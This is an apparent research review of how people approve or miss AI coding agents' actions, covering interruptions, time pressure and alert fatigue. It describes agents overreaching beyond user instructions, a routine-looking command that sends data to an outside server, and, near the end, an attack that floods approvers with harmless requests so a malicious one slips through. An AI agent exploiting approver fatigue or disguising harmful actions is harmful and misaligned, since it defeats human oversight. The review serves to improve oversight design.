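There is good evidence on the other side. The most relevant experiment is *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation* (Soares, Price and colleagues, 2018), because the interruption was itself a yes-or-no decision. Thirty-five emergency physicians watched videos of patient presentations, knowing they would have to answer questions about them. Once a minute, someone handed them a heart tracing, an X-ray or a laboratory result from an unknown patient in the waiting area, and they had 15 seconds to decide whether it needed action. In a later session, they judged a similar set of results without interruption.

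Physicians read 89% of the heart tracings correctly when the tracings interrupted the video and 91% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They caught 82% of the heart attacks in the interrupted session and 81% in the uninterrupted one. The uninterrupted session always came second and had no time limit, so practice and extra time should both have improved accuracy in it. That makes the small gap stronger evidence that interruptions did little harm. But the study was designed to detect a difference of ten percentage points in overall accuracy and could have missed a smaller one.

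Interruptions may still have caused more false alarms. Physicians correctly cleared 90% of tracings without a heart attack when interrupted and 97% otherwise, though this difference also missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Interruption did make them less accurate when they felt unsure of a reading. Soares and colleagues propose that physicians learn to recognise these risky cases. Programmers supervising an agent may find this harder, because in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, those who missed the silent defects were nearly as confident as those who fixed them.

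The possible rise in false alarms is the opposite of what happened with the chest X-rays. Perhaps interrupted people fall back on whichever answer seems safest or easiest. A physician looking at a possible heart attack would then bring the patient in, while an approver in the middle of other work would probably approve the request. No study here tests that explanation.

There is also serious counterevidence to the claim that interruptions harm the work people return to. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* (Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues, 2022) reports three randomised experiments in which residents in Saudi Arabia diagnosed written cases. The experiments did not show that interruptions affected the residents' diagnostic reasoning. The first experiment interrupted residents with puzzles, and the second used realistic questions from colleagues and prevented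 residents from going back to the first part of the case afterwards. The third added time pressure.

| Experiment | Residents | Accuracy, interrupted | Accuracy, not interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 42 | 0.88 out of 2 | 0.91 out of 2 |
| Colleagues' questions | 78 | 0.95 out of 2 | 0.94 out of 2 |
| Questions and pressure to hurry | 30 | 0.42 out of 1 | 0.37 out of 1 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Interrupted residents took longer in all three experiments, and clearly longer in the second, where they averaged 699 seconds per case, compared with 505 for uninterrupted residents. Alajaji and colleagues suggest that physicians usually have enough mental capacity left to recover, and note that residents in the second experiment seemed to treat it like an exam, which may have made them unusually careful. *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department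 Work*, a systematic review, also found that interruptions were associated with heavier mental workload and delays, but only one of the studies it reviewed linked them to a higher rate of errors.

Interruptions don't always lead to bad decisions. Memory probably explains much of the difference between the heart-tracing and permission-warning results. In the heart-tracing study, the video paused, the whole tracing was on the page and reading it was a practised skill. In the permission-warning study, people in the scanner had to remember a code and recall a list of rules they had only just learned. The studies differ in many other ways, but if this explanation is right, a request to run a numbered migration is more like a permission warning, because the approver has to remember what the migration contains. A request that showed the column to be deleted and the time of the last backup would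 be more like a heart tracing.

Some interruptions are also necessary. In US emergency departments, heart tracings can't wait for a quiet moment, because guidelines call for a physician to read each one within ten minutes of the patient's arrival. In an operating theatre, an interruption may bring information that prevents a mistake. But answering immediately can be risky. Westbrook and colleagues cite a simulation in which every anaesthetist who responded immediately to an interruption went on to transfuse blood without checking it. An urgent request may justify interrupting an approver, but the approver may still do better to finish the current step before answering.

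### When coding agents should interrupt

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) note in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that asking interrupts the developer, but carrying on under a wrong assumption can create work to fix later. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research showing that developers take 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption when fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes when working on architecture or security. On those figures, a question that takes ten seconds to answer can use up far more of the developer's time. The paper also cites a study of 17 developers in which self-interruptions could be more disruptive than external ones. Holding back requests may therefore do little to reduce disruption if developers keep stopping to check whether the agent is stuck.

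Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, asking each about both reviewing code and approving actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. This may be partly because requests for actions tend to come at less convenient times than code reviews, though the survey didn't test this. Often approving just one type of low-risk action without close review, such as reading files, could also place a careful developer in the 61%.

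The best field evidence on timing comes from *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers added a feature to a code editor made by JetBrains, the software company where two of them work. The feature offered to improve the developer's code at certain moments, and 15 professional developers used it in their ordinary work for five days. They took up 52% of the 155 offers made after a commit, which is when a developer saves a finished piece of work to the project's history. They took up 31% of the 39 offers made after they had turned down an edit from the AI, and actively dismissed 62%. One participant said that after a commit, developers are "still in the mindset of wanting to submit good code".

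This supports asking at the end of a piece of work, but the situations compared differ in more than timing. A developer who has just rejected the AI's edit has a reason to be tired of its suggestions, regardless of when they come. The offers were also optional advice, and taking one up doesn't show how well the developer judged it.

Developers in the study took 45 seconds to respond to code that came from the AI's offers and 101 seconds when they had started the conversation themselves. Kuo and colleagues take the shorter time as a sign that the suggestions fitted the developer's work, but it could equally mean that developers looked less closely. The figures also compare the AI's offers with the developers' own questions, so they don't show whether the timing of an offer matters.

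Other designs look for signs that the developer is busy. The system in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) withholds suggestions while a developer is typing fast, making frequent corrections or dealing with many errors. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) describes an assistant that checks whether the developer has just finished a subtask, such as writing a block of code or running the program. An editor can easily collect these signals, but they don't show whether the developer is in a meeting, on the phone or sitting still and thinking hard.

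Better timing makes people more receptive. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* cites a study in which delaying code suggestions raised the share that developers accepted from 4.9% to 18.6%. A higher acceptance rate is a success for a product that offers suggestions, but for an approval step it would be an improvement only if the extra approvals were for harmless actions.

Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred confirming at points during the agent's task to confirming everything at the end. Earlier checks can stop an agent before it builds on a mistake, but they interrupt the approver more often. This finding is also about what people prefer, and none of these studies of coding tools measured whether approvers caught more harmful actions when the agent asked at a better time.

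### What counts as a good moment

On this evidence, the best time to ask is when the approver is waiting with nothing else to do, and the next best is just after they finish a piece of work. The approver also needs to be able to do the check the request requires. A developer who has just committed code but is about to walk into a meeting can't inspect a database backup, even though they have reached a natural pause. It also helps if the request concerns something already on the approver's mind, as the antibiotic reminder did on the ward round.

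An agent may reach a natural point to ask for approval while the approver is busy with other work. When the agent finishes writing the migration, for example, the developer may be in the middle of fixing the tax bug. Most agent requests can wait, and the agent can sometimes do other work that doesn't depend on the answer. Urgent requests, such as one to stop an agent's job that is already overwriting customer records, have to interrupt the approver.

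For the shop's migration, the agent could test the script, show a quiet notice that a request is waiting, and display the request when the developer commits the tax fix or opens the agent's window. If the request can't wait, the developer can write down the two tax figures before reading it. That takes a few seconds and frees the memory that the participants in the scanner had to keep in use.

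## Deciding under time pressure

An approver who gives a request their full attention may still not have enough time to check it. Suppose the shop's developer needs four minutes to read the migration script and find out whether last night's backup worked, but the maintenance window closes in two. With a hard deadline like this, the developer at least knows how much time is left and can do the most important check first.

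A growing queue has no fixed end point. If requests arrive every two minutes and each takes three minutes to check, ten are waiting after an hour. Every extra minute spent on one request delays all the requests behind it, so the approver has to keep deciding how much care to give up.

The developer may also feel pressure because an agent, or a colleague who needs its results, is waiting for the answer. Leaving an agent idle usually matters little, but a colleague standing by the desk is hard to ignore. The experiments below all use deadlines, which are easy to add to a laboratory task, so they provide less evidence about queues and waiting colleagues.

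### Why hurry favours the default

Working faster makes approvers less accurate when they skip a check that would have changed their answer. The kind of mistake they make depends on what they do with a request they haven't finished checking.

Suppose a harmful migration has a single fault, equally likely to be in any of four places, and each place takes a minute to check. An approver with two minutes will find the fault half the time. If they approve whenever they find no problem, they will stop half of the harmful migrations and refuse no sound ones, whereas if they refuse anything they haven't fully checked, they will stop every migration, harmful or sound.

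Most approval steps favour approving, because it takes one keypress and ends the interruption. Anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information, may add to this, since the approver starts from the action the agent has proposed. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) cites research suggesting that adjusting away from an anchor takes effort, and that people may stop adjusting sooner when short of time.

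Before their programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without checking. One said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless". Another said that when they were really busy, they might not notice they were skipping the check.

### Early experiments with AI advice

Swaroop and colleagues asked people online to choose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying logical rules to each alien's symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers measured how often people gave the same answer as the AI when its advice was inferior or wrong. Participants under time pressure saw a clock for the whole session and a 60-second countdown for each alien. The countdown turned red at zero, but people could still answer.

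The larger experiment had 316 participants, who worked for 20 minutes either with or without the timers. The accuracy score gave half marks for an inferior medicine.

| When the AI's advice appeared | Timers | Accuracy | Seconds per question | Followed flawed advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| Never | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| With the question | No | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| With the question | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
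| After the person's first answer | No | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| After the person's first answer | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

When the advice came with the question, people under time pressure followed flawed advice much more often (p = 0.008). Their accuracy fell by only three points, presumably because they also followed more of the good advice, so a manager who tracked only accuracy would have seen little sign of the problem.

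The timers hurt people without AI advice most, so advice can help someone in a hurry even if they trust it too much. Some of the flawed advice was also harmless, since an inferior medicine still treated the alien. A fourth group, which received a random mix of the three arrangements, followed flawed advice 50% of the time without timers and 44% with them, so the effect may depend on how people expect advice to arrive.

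In the other experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. The share following flawed advice that came with the question was 56% with timers and 51% without, a difference that could be chance. But people who had worked with a timer kept working fast after it was removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare. If approvers do the same, a rush before a software release could also affect how they review later requests, when they have more time.

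In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), participants solved spatial puzzles and estimated counts, giving their own answer before they saw the AI's. They were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to make the final decision.

These participants already had an answer when the advice arrived, and they generally stuck to it. People who saw the AI's advice with the question probably started from the AI's answer instead. Both results fit the idea that people in a hurry tend to keep the answer they start from. But Swaroop and colleagues found that time pressure made even people who answered first slightly more likely to follow flawed advice, though the timers in that study limited both the first answer and the revision. Approving an agent's action is more like getting advice with the question, since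 the approver normally sees the agent's proposal before forming a view.

### Experiments with professionals in 2026

More recent experiments have tested professionals on tasks closer to their own work. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) recruited 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first unaided and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown.

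The researchers measured reliance as

reliance = |final − own| / (|final − own| + |final − AI|)

where "own" is the person's unaided estimate and "final" is the one they gave after seeing the AI's. Someone who first said 20%, saw the AI say 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017).

Experts' greater reliance on the AI didn't lead them to reverse more correct judgements. Rosbach and colleagues counted cases where an expert's initial estimate was on the correct side of a clinically important 25% threshold, but the expert then followed a wrong AI estimate across it. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or 7% in both. Each set of 280 includes images where the AI was right, so 7% understates how often experts followed bad advice when they got it.

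In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. An approver can only allow or refuse an action, so the number of wrong answers matters more than the size of each error. The study found no increase in wrong answers with the countdown, although 19 cases in each condition are too few to rule one out. Average error with AI help was also nearly the same, at 12.2 points with the countdown and 11.7 without. Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in a real clinic usually comes from the number of cases, which a countdown may not reproduce.

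*Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) studied time pressure over hours instead of seconds. The researchers gave 40 experienced freelance developers either one hour or four hours to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. They counted each developer's steps from screen and keyboard recordings, and had an AI model estimate how many steps the same work would have taken without AI. The offloading score is the share of those estimated steps that AI saved, so a developer who took six steps instead of an estimated ten scored 0.4.

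The average score was 0.451 with the one-hour limit and 0.308 with the four-hour limit (p = 0.018). Developers with less time reused more of the AI's output directly and went back and forth with it less. Developers with higher scores generally gave poorer answers to questions about how the finished application worked, although some developers used AI heavily to learn and still understood the result well.

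Padmakumar and colleagues ran the study mainly to test the score, and treated it as established that time pressure increases reliance. They would have taken a null result as evidence against the score rather than that assumption, so the result is weaker evidence about time pressure than the p-value suggests. Handing more work to AI can also be a sensible response to a short deadline, and the study doesn't show whether the developers accepted more mistakes.

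### Doctors running late

Sittig, Krall and colleagues (2006, *A survey of factors affecting clinician acceptance of clinical decision support*) sent a survey to all 225 adult primary care doctors at a health organisation in the north-western United States. Of the 110 who replied, 80% said they were less likely to accept computer advice when behind schedule, and 84% said they were more than 20 minutes late at least some of the time.

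Hurried doctors reported rejecting advice, whereas hurried people in the alien experiment accepted more of it. The difference in defaults explains both results, because a doctor can carry on with the original plan by ignoring an alert, while a participant can move on to the next alien by agreeing with the AI.

The survey is weak evidence that this affected what doctors did. Doctors who were often late reported accepting alerts about as often as doctors who were rarely late. The paper's discussion describes a strong correlation between lateness and accepting safety alerts, which contradicts its results. Doctors may be right that they accept fewer alerts on a bad day, even if habitually late doctors are no different overall. But they were estimating their own behaviour, and ignoring an alert is sometimes correct.

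Sittig and colleagues considered turning some alerts off when a doctor is running very late, but noted that the alerts may be most useful then.

### Judges facing a public deadline

US federal judges have life tenure and fixed salaries, but twice a year a public list names those with motions pending for more than six months. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, former judge Nancy Gertner worried that the list pushed judges into actions such as dismissing cases, and she suggested that researchers study it.

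Miguel de Figueiredo, who also led the Utah warrant study, worked with Alexandra Lahav and Peter Siegelman to study how federal judges respond to deadlines in *The Six-Month List and the Unintended Consequences of Judicial Accountability*. They used records of all federal civil cases from 1980 to 2017 and a sample of motions for summary judgment, which ask a judge to decide a case without a trial. Judges closed substantially more cases and decided more motions in the week before each six-month list. The list shortened the average wait for a decision by 10 to 30 days, but lengthened it for some motions whose deadlines were far off. The researchers also found what they call suggestive evidence that judges made more errors.

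In *Non-Monetary Incentives and Bureaucratic Performance*, Petkun isolated the effect of deadlines by comparing motions filed just before and just after a cutoff date. A judge has between about seven and thirteen months to decide a motion before it can appear on the list, depending on when it was filed. Motions on either side of the cutoff should be similar, but the later ones get six extra months. Petkun found that judges decided the motions with the tightest deadlines about 14% faster, and that appeal courts were more likely to reverse those decisions.

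In most versions of the analysis in the supplementary tables of Petkun's *Social Sanctions & Bureaucratic Performance* (2025), six extra months added three to five percentage points to the share of decisions that appeal courts upheld. The difference vanished when Petkun compared only motions filed within a week of the cutoff, and it wasn't statistically significant in some other versions. A reversal also shows only that a higher court disagreed, and the losing side often doesn't appeal.

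The two studies largely agree on the facts, since both found faster decisions and some sign of lower quality. They differ more in how they judge the list. De Figueiredo, Lahav and Siegelman call it an unnecessary burden and think rewarding judges for speed is probably a mistake. Petkun presents it as proof that publicity can influence even well-protected professionals, though with drawbacks. Later delays cancelled part of the time saved, and the overall saving was only about 4%.

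The deadline barely changed how many motions judges granted or denied, which suggests that hurry doesn't always push people towards one answer. Perhaps neither answer was much easier, because a judge normally has to give reasons either way. If refusing an AI action were as easy as approving it, hurried approvers might no longer lean towards approval, though they could still wrongly approve and wrongly refuse more actions.

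### Skill or skimming?

Quick decisions can be good. In the study by Soares and colleagues, emergency physicians read heart tracings almost as accurately in 15 seconds as with no time limit. Someone who has read thousands of tracings can recognise a dangerous one at a glance. In the pathology experiment, more experienced staff relied less on the AI.

People build that kind of skill by seeing many similar cases and finding out soon afterwards whether they were right. Approvers get plenty of repetition but little feedback, because a careless sign-off often has no visible result. Skill also can't replace information missing from the request.

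The time an approver takes doesn't by itself determine the quality of the decision. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. People who saw an ordinary short prompt had little to check, so they took a median of only 16 seconds, and they approved 55% of the forbidden actions. With a full log of the agent's earlier steps, people took 39 seconds and approved 32.5%. A third version organised the same facts around the action's consequences, and people took 33 seconds and approved 24.2%. The difference between 32.5% and 24.2% could be due to chance, but people who saw the third version decided faster than those who read the log and showed no sign of deciding worse.

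Several signs help distinguish skilled approvers from those who are skimming. A skilled approver should slow down for an unusual request, while someone skimming spends the same few seconds on everything. A skilled approver should also be able to explain afterwards what the action would have changed, and should notice if a familiar command names the production database instead of the test copy. The best evidence is how many harmful requests an approver catches when answering quickly. If they refuse as many in ten seconds as in two minutes, speed isn't making them miss harmful requests.

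An approver's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

### A reading-time check

A simple calculation can identify sign-offs that came too quickly for the approver to have read the request:

minimum reading time = number of words ÷ words read per minute

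A 900-word request takes 3 minutes 45 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, a typical speed for adults. An approver who answers in 30 seconds has had time to read about 120 words, or 13% of it. Reading all of it in that time would require 1,800 words a minute, three times the speed at which people scan a page for particular words, so the approver hasn't read most of the request word by word.

Approving a script faster than the estimated reading time doesn't prove that the approver was careless. If 600 of the 900 words are standard text the approver already knows, the other 300 take only 75 seconds. The approver may also know what the script contains from watching the agent write it. The check works better for approvals than for refusals, because a single problem in the first line can justify a refusal. A ten-minute gap doesn't show that the approver read carefully, since they may have left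 the window open while doing something else. Code and database commands usually take longer to understand than ordinary prose, so the calculation tends to underestimate the time needed to review them.

The same arithmetic can show that a workload is impossible before anyone makes a mistake. Reading twenty 900-word requests takes 75 minutes, so an approver who receives twenty an hour can't read them all, however conscientious they are. An approver also can't finish reading a request of that length if it expires after two minutes. If approvers will realistically have 30 seconds per request, everything they need to know has to fit in about 120 words.

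## Heavy workload and repeated requests

A developer with no deadline and nothing else to do can still sign off carelessly on the sixtieth request of the afternoon if the first fifty-nine were harmless. If most careless sign-offs happen because approvers get many similar requests, improving the approver's setting won't prevent many of them.

Requests can wear down an approver's attention through habituation, as the messages become familiar, or through overload, when there is more to process than the approver has time or mental capacity for. The common phrase "alert fatigue" does not distinguish between the two. For example, Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, use it both for gradual desensitisation and for the effect of alerts that are too numerous or too vague.

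Overload and habituation would affect the developer's decisions differently. Suppose the shop's agent sends the developer forty requests on Monday and three on Tuesday. If overload is the problem, the developer decides poorly on Monday even in the first week with the agent, gives an unusual request no more attention than a routine one, and decides well on Tuesday. If habituation is the problem, the developer starts out careful and gets worse over the weeks, handles Tuesday's three requests as automatically as Monday's forty, and still notices a request that looks different.

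### Clinical alerts

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations on the records of 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of primary care centres in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as a vaccine that was due, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

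The researchers measured the amount of work by how many patients and visits a clinician had in a year. They measured its complexity mainly by the number of alerts per visit and how many kinds of illness the patients had. They couldn't check a million alerts for usefulness, so they instead counted repeats, which were alerts the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Repeats made up about a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders and a third of the drug warnings.

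The table gives the change in acceptance, adjusted for the other factors. A ratio of 0.70 means the acceptance rate was 30% lower.

| Difference between clinicians | Reminders | Drug warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 100 more visits a year | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.00 (not significant) |
| One more reminder per visit | 0.70 | 1.49 |
| One more drug warning per visit | 1.91 | 1.39 (not significant) |
| Repeats up by 5 percentage points | 0.90 | 0.84 (not significant) |
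| One more kind of illness per patient | 0.49 (p = 0.06) | 0.37 (not significant) |

The results for reminders mostly support overload as the explanation. On these figures, if clinicians who get three reminders per visit accept 20% of them, similar clinicians who get five would accept about 10%. However, clinicians who got more drug warnings accepted more reminders, which counts against overload. Ancker and colleagues suspect that this is due to something they didn't measure, such as having patients who take many drugs.

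The drug warning results can't show whether a higher workload lowers acceptance, because acceptance was already near zero (a floor effect). Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the warnings, and the typical clinician accepted none. The clearest difference was between professions, with nurse practitioners more than four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug warning.

To test habituation, the researchers tracked 46 clinicians' acceptance of six new reminders month by month. Habituation should have produced high acceptance at first and then a decline. Only the flu vaccination reminder followed that pattern, and its acceptance probably fell because patients seen late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for about six months and then declined slowly, and the remaining three showed no clear trend.

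This is weaker evidence against habituation than it looks. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so many may have stopped paying attention to reminders in general before the six new ones appeared. The effect of repeats is also ambiguous. Ancker and colleagues count it as part of overload, because useless alerts take effort to dismiss, but repetition also causes habituation. When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode 88% of its repeats, possibly because their original reason still applied. For example, a patient who refused a vaccine in March may well refuse it again in June.

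The finding that the amount of work made no difference also needs care. Visits per year mostly reflect how much someone worked, and someone who works two days a week can be rushed on both. The study had no data on interruptions or time pressure. The researchers did not judge whether clinicians were right to accept or override, so the study measures responsiveness, not error.

Ancker and colleagues review earlier studies that support both explanations. After one children's hospital removed irrelevant drug alerts, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%, which is consistent with overload. In a trial of alerts that asked doctors to recruit patients for research, the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks, which looks like habituation. But an influential review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

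*Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) followed the same doctors for longer and found that overrides increased, but only after a year. It analysed 2.7 million medication alerts to 993 doctors at a large Seoul hospital over the first 18 months of a new records system. The alerts appeared as a line of text under the prescription, so a doctor could override one by simply carrying on. Doctors overrode 61.9% of them overall. The override rate began to rise at month 12, and the average doctor's rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve.

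Habituation is a natural explanation. Cha and colleagues suggest that a year of use may have led to both familiarity and fatigue. The timing is odd, though, because attention to a repeated message should start falling early rather than hold for a year. The number of alerts also rose after the first year, so doctors had more to process as they became more used to the system.

The increase in overrides was smallest among the quarter of doctors who received the fewest alerts, and about 2.6 to 3.3 points larger in the other three quarters. The paper's margins of error for these figures are a few hundredths of a point, which is implausibly small for 993 doctors who varied so much. A rough recalculation that counts each doctor once gives a margin of about 1.5 points. The gap between the lowest quarter and the rest would still exceed that margin, but the differences among the other three quarters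 would not. As in New York, nobody checked which overrides were appropriate.

### What the 93% figure means

People who argue that approvers stop reading often cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic gives the figure in one sentence of its engineering post on auto mode, to explain why it built an alternative to manual approval. The post doesn't give the period, the number of users or the kinds of command the figure covers.

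Like any approval rate, the 93% figure can't show how many harmful requests users caught. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful. Users would approve 93% of all requests if they caught every harmful one and refused 6.1% of the harmless ones, or if they caught no harmful ones and refused 7.1% of the harmless ones. The two cases differ by only one percentage point in how often users refuse harmless requests, and nobody has measured that rate.

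The later approval rate of 97% means that the refusal rate more than halved, from 7% to 3%. Users could have become habituated, but the agent could also have made fewer bad requests, or the approvals could have been counted differently. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, though it also thinks a rate this high suggests reflexive clicking.

The approval rate also leaves out actions that users have allowed to run without asking them. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without approval, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. People tired of prompts are probably more likely to do this, so there may be even less review than the approval rate suggests.

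### Experiments on repeated agent requests

Anthropic also reports an experiment that measured detection directly. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Once per session, the company replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

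This is the most direct evidence that people get worse at approving as agent requests accumulate. The prompts came one at a time, which fits habituation better than overload. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers to begin with. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the command appeared. It was also arguing for its own automatic reviewer, and it doesn't report how often testers refused safe requests.

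Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in the session and about 95% later. Even if the build-up of prompts caused all of that increase, it explains the smaller part of the problem, because the miss rate was already high before testers had time to tire. They may have brought habits from their daily work, failed to understand the commands, or cared less because the code wasn't their own.

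scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that players of an informal browser game missed about a third of threats, compared with 86% for Anthropic's testers. The game recorded about 409,000 decisions to approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. Around 34% of the commands were threats, and the game had warned players to expect them.

The two groups faced different commands in different circumstances, but their expectations probably explain part of the gap. Someone who sees a threat in every third command has reason to keep checking, while someone who has seen fifty harmless requests has learned, correctly, that this agent rarely asks for anything dangerous. Ancker and colleagues raise a similar possibility for clinicians, citing research in which people respond to a signal about as often as responding proves useful. Such learning is hard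 to tell apart from habituation, but it depends on how many requests are harmless rather than on how alike they look.

In the game, misses fell over the first few commands and then rose towards the end of a run. The game's author sees the rise as a possible sign of fatigue but notes that time was also running out. Time pressure fits the pattern better, because misses rose at the end of short and long runs alike. Fatigue from the number of commands should have set in after roughly the same number in each.

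Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, varied the number of approval requests in an experiment with 113 people who didn't work in software. Participants supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to decide whether to approve each of the 18 actions. For another group, an AI model had allowed eight harmless actions in advance, so people reviewed only the other ten, including all seven that overreached.

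| | 18 requests | 10 requests |
|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% |
| Average time per request | 7.9 seconds | 12.0 seconds |

People with fewer requests spent about 50% longer on each one, possibly because the model had removed the easiest, but they did not block more of the overreaching actions. If overload or habituation were impairing review, people with fewer requests should have blocked more, though 18 requests may be too few to cause either. People who knew that a model had screened some actions may also have trusted the rest more, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of requests.

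A third group in the experiment wrote standing rules before the day began. They chose "ask" for most of the rules and received an average of 10.9 requests. When an overreaching action reached them as a request, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the people who had to answer all 18 requests. Yan can't explain the difference, and the comparison covers only actions that each person's own rules sent back for approval. Still, the result shows that receiving fewer requests doesn't by itself make people stricter.

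### What software practitioners report

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of the 107 practitioners who answered the questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher, since people may not notice the change or may not want to admit it.

One practitioner described both habituation and overload in an interview, saying "I stopped caring" about having seen similar requests for a while and, elsewhere, that there was no way to go through all of them. Another said that reading each request before answering "really is exhausting". People can experience both problems at once, so asking them is unlikely to reveal which one does more damage.

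Practitioners also say they save their attention for requests that look risky. In the survey, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra system privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. If they really do this, habituation to routine requests matters less, because the dangerous ones still stand out.

The strategy fails when a harmful action looks routine. Players of the browser game missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, but 64.7% approved one called "npm run analyze", which sounds like an ordinary check of the project. The agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that the command would send data to an outside server. The shop's numbered migration would look just as routine.

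Some permission systems learn from past approvals and then approve similar actions automatically. Based on their interviews, Salerno and colleagues warn that if people gave those approvals because they were tired or rushing to deliver, the system would turn careless decisions into a lasting rule.

### When users stop the requests altogether

When users get too many approval requests, many turn them off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where developers record software problems. In 158 of the reports, someone had suffered actual harm, such as a wiped drive or a leaked password. The rest demonstrated a possible attack or described a weakness.

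Zhong and colleagues judged that a failure of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, actions ran without individual approval because the user had turned off the prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" doesn't show the code in that file. A few reports involved both. Other causes often contributed too, including mistakes by the model (168 reports) and failures in the program that runs its commands (218).

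The researchers say that users who switch prompts off accept the risk because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. If so, these users stopped reviewing requests because there were too many, which left no sign-off to judge. But the analysis has no category for someone who received a clear request and approved it without reading it, so it can't show how common that is.

Public reports also can't show how often harm occurs, because nobody knows how many sessions they came from. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports (28%), and a similar share of interactive Claude Code sessions (25%) starts with permission checks bypassed. The two figures cover different products and periods, so the similarity may mean little, but the 80 reports alone don't prove that switching prompts off makes harm more likely. Identifying the causes also took some judgement. The researchers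 labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

### A model of limited capacity

If every request uses up some of the approver's attention, asking about more actions could let more harmful ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a model. A guard, which is a program that scores each of an agent's actions for risk, sends the riskier ones to a person. The person's reliability, meaning the chance of stopping a dangerous action, depends on how many requests they have already reviewed:

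reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of requests reviewed so far and C is the person's capacity. If C is 25, the person catches everything for the first 25 requests. Reliability then drops by two percentage points with each request, reaching 50% at the 50th and its minimum of 20% at the 65th.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions chosen to be hard to judge. With a capacity of 25, sending every action to the person let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% let 42% through, because the person was less tired when the dangerous ones arrived. Sending even fewer raised the share again, because the guard then allowed more dangerous actions by itself.

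The model also covers an attack in which someone who has gained influence over the agent buries one malicious action among harmless ones, so that the approver is worn out when it arrives. With a guard that sends the person 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions produce 44 requests, 19 more than the person's capacity of 25. The malicious action then has about a 40% chance of getting through. With a guard that sends only 26% of routine actions, the attacker would need about 100 harmless actions before the person's reliability fell at all.

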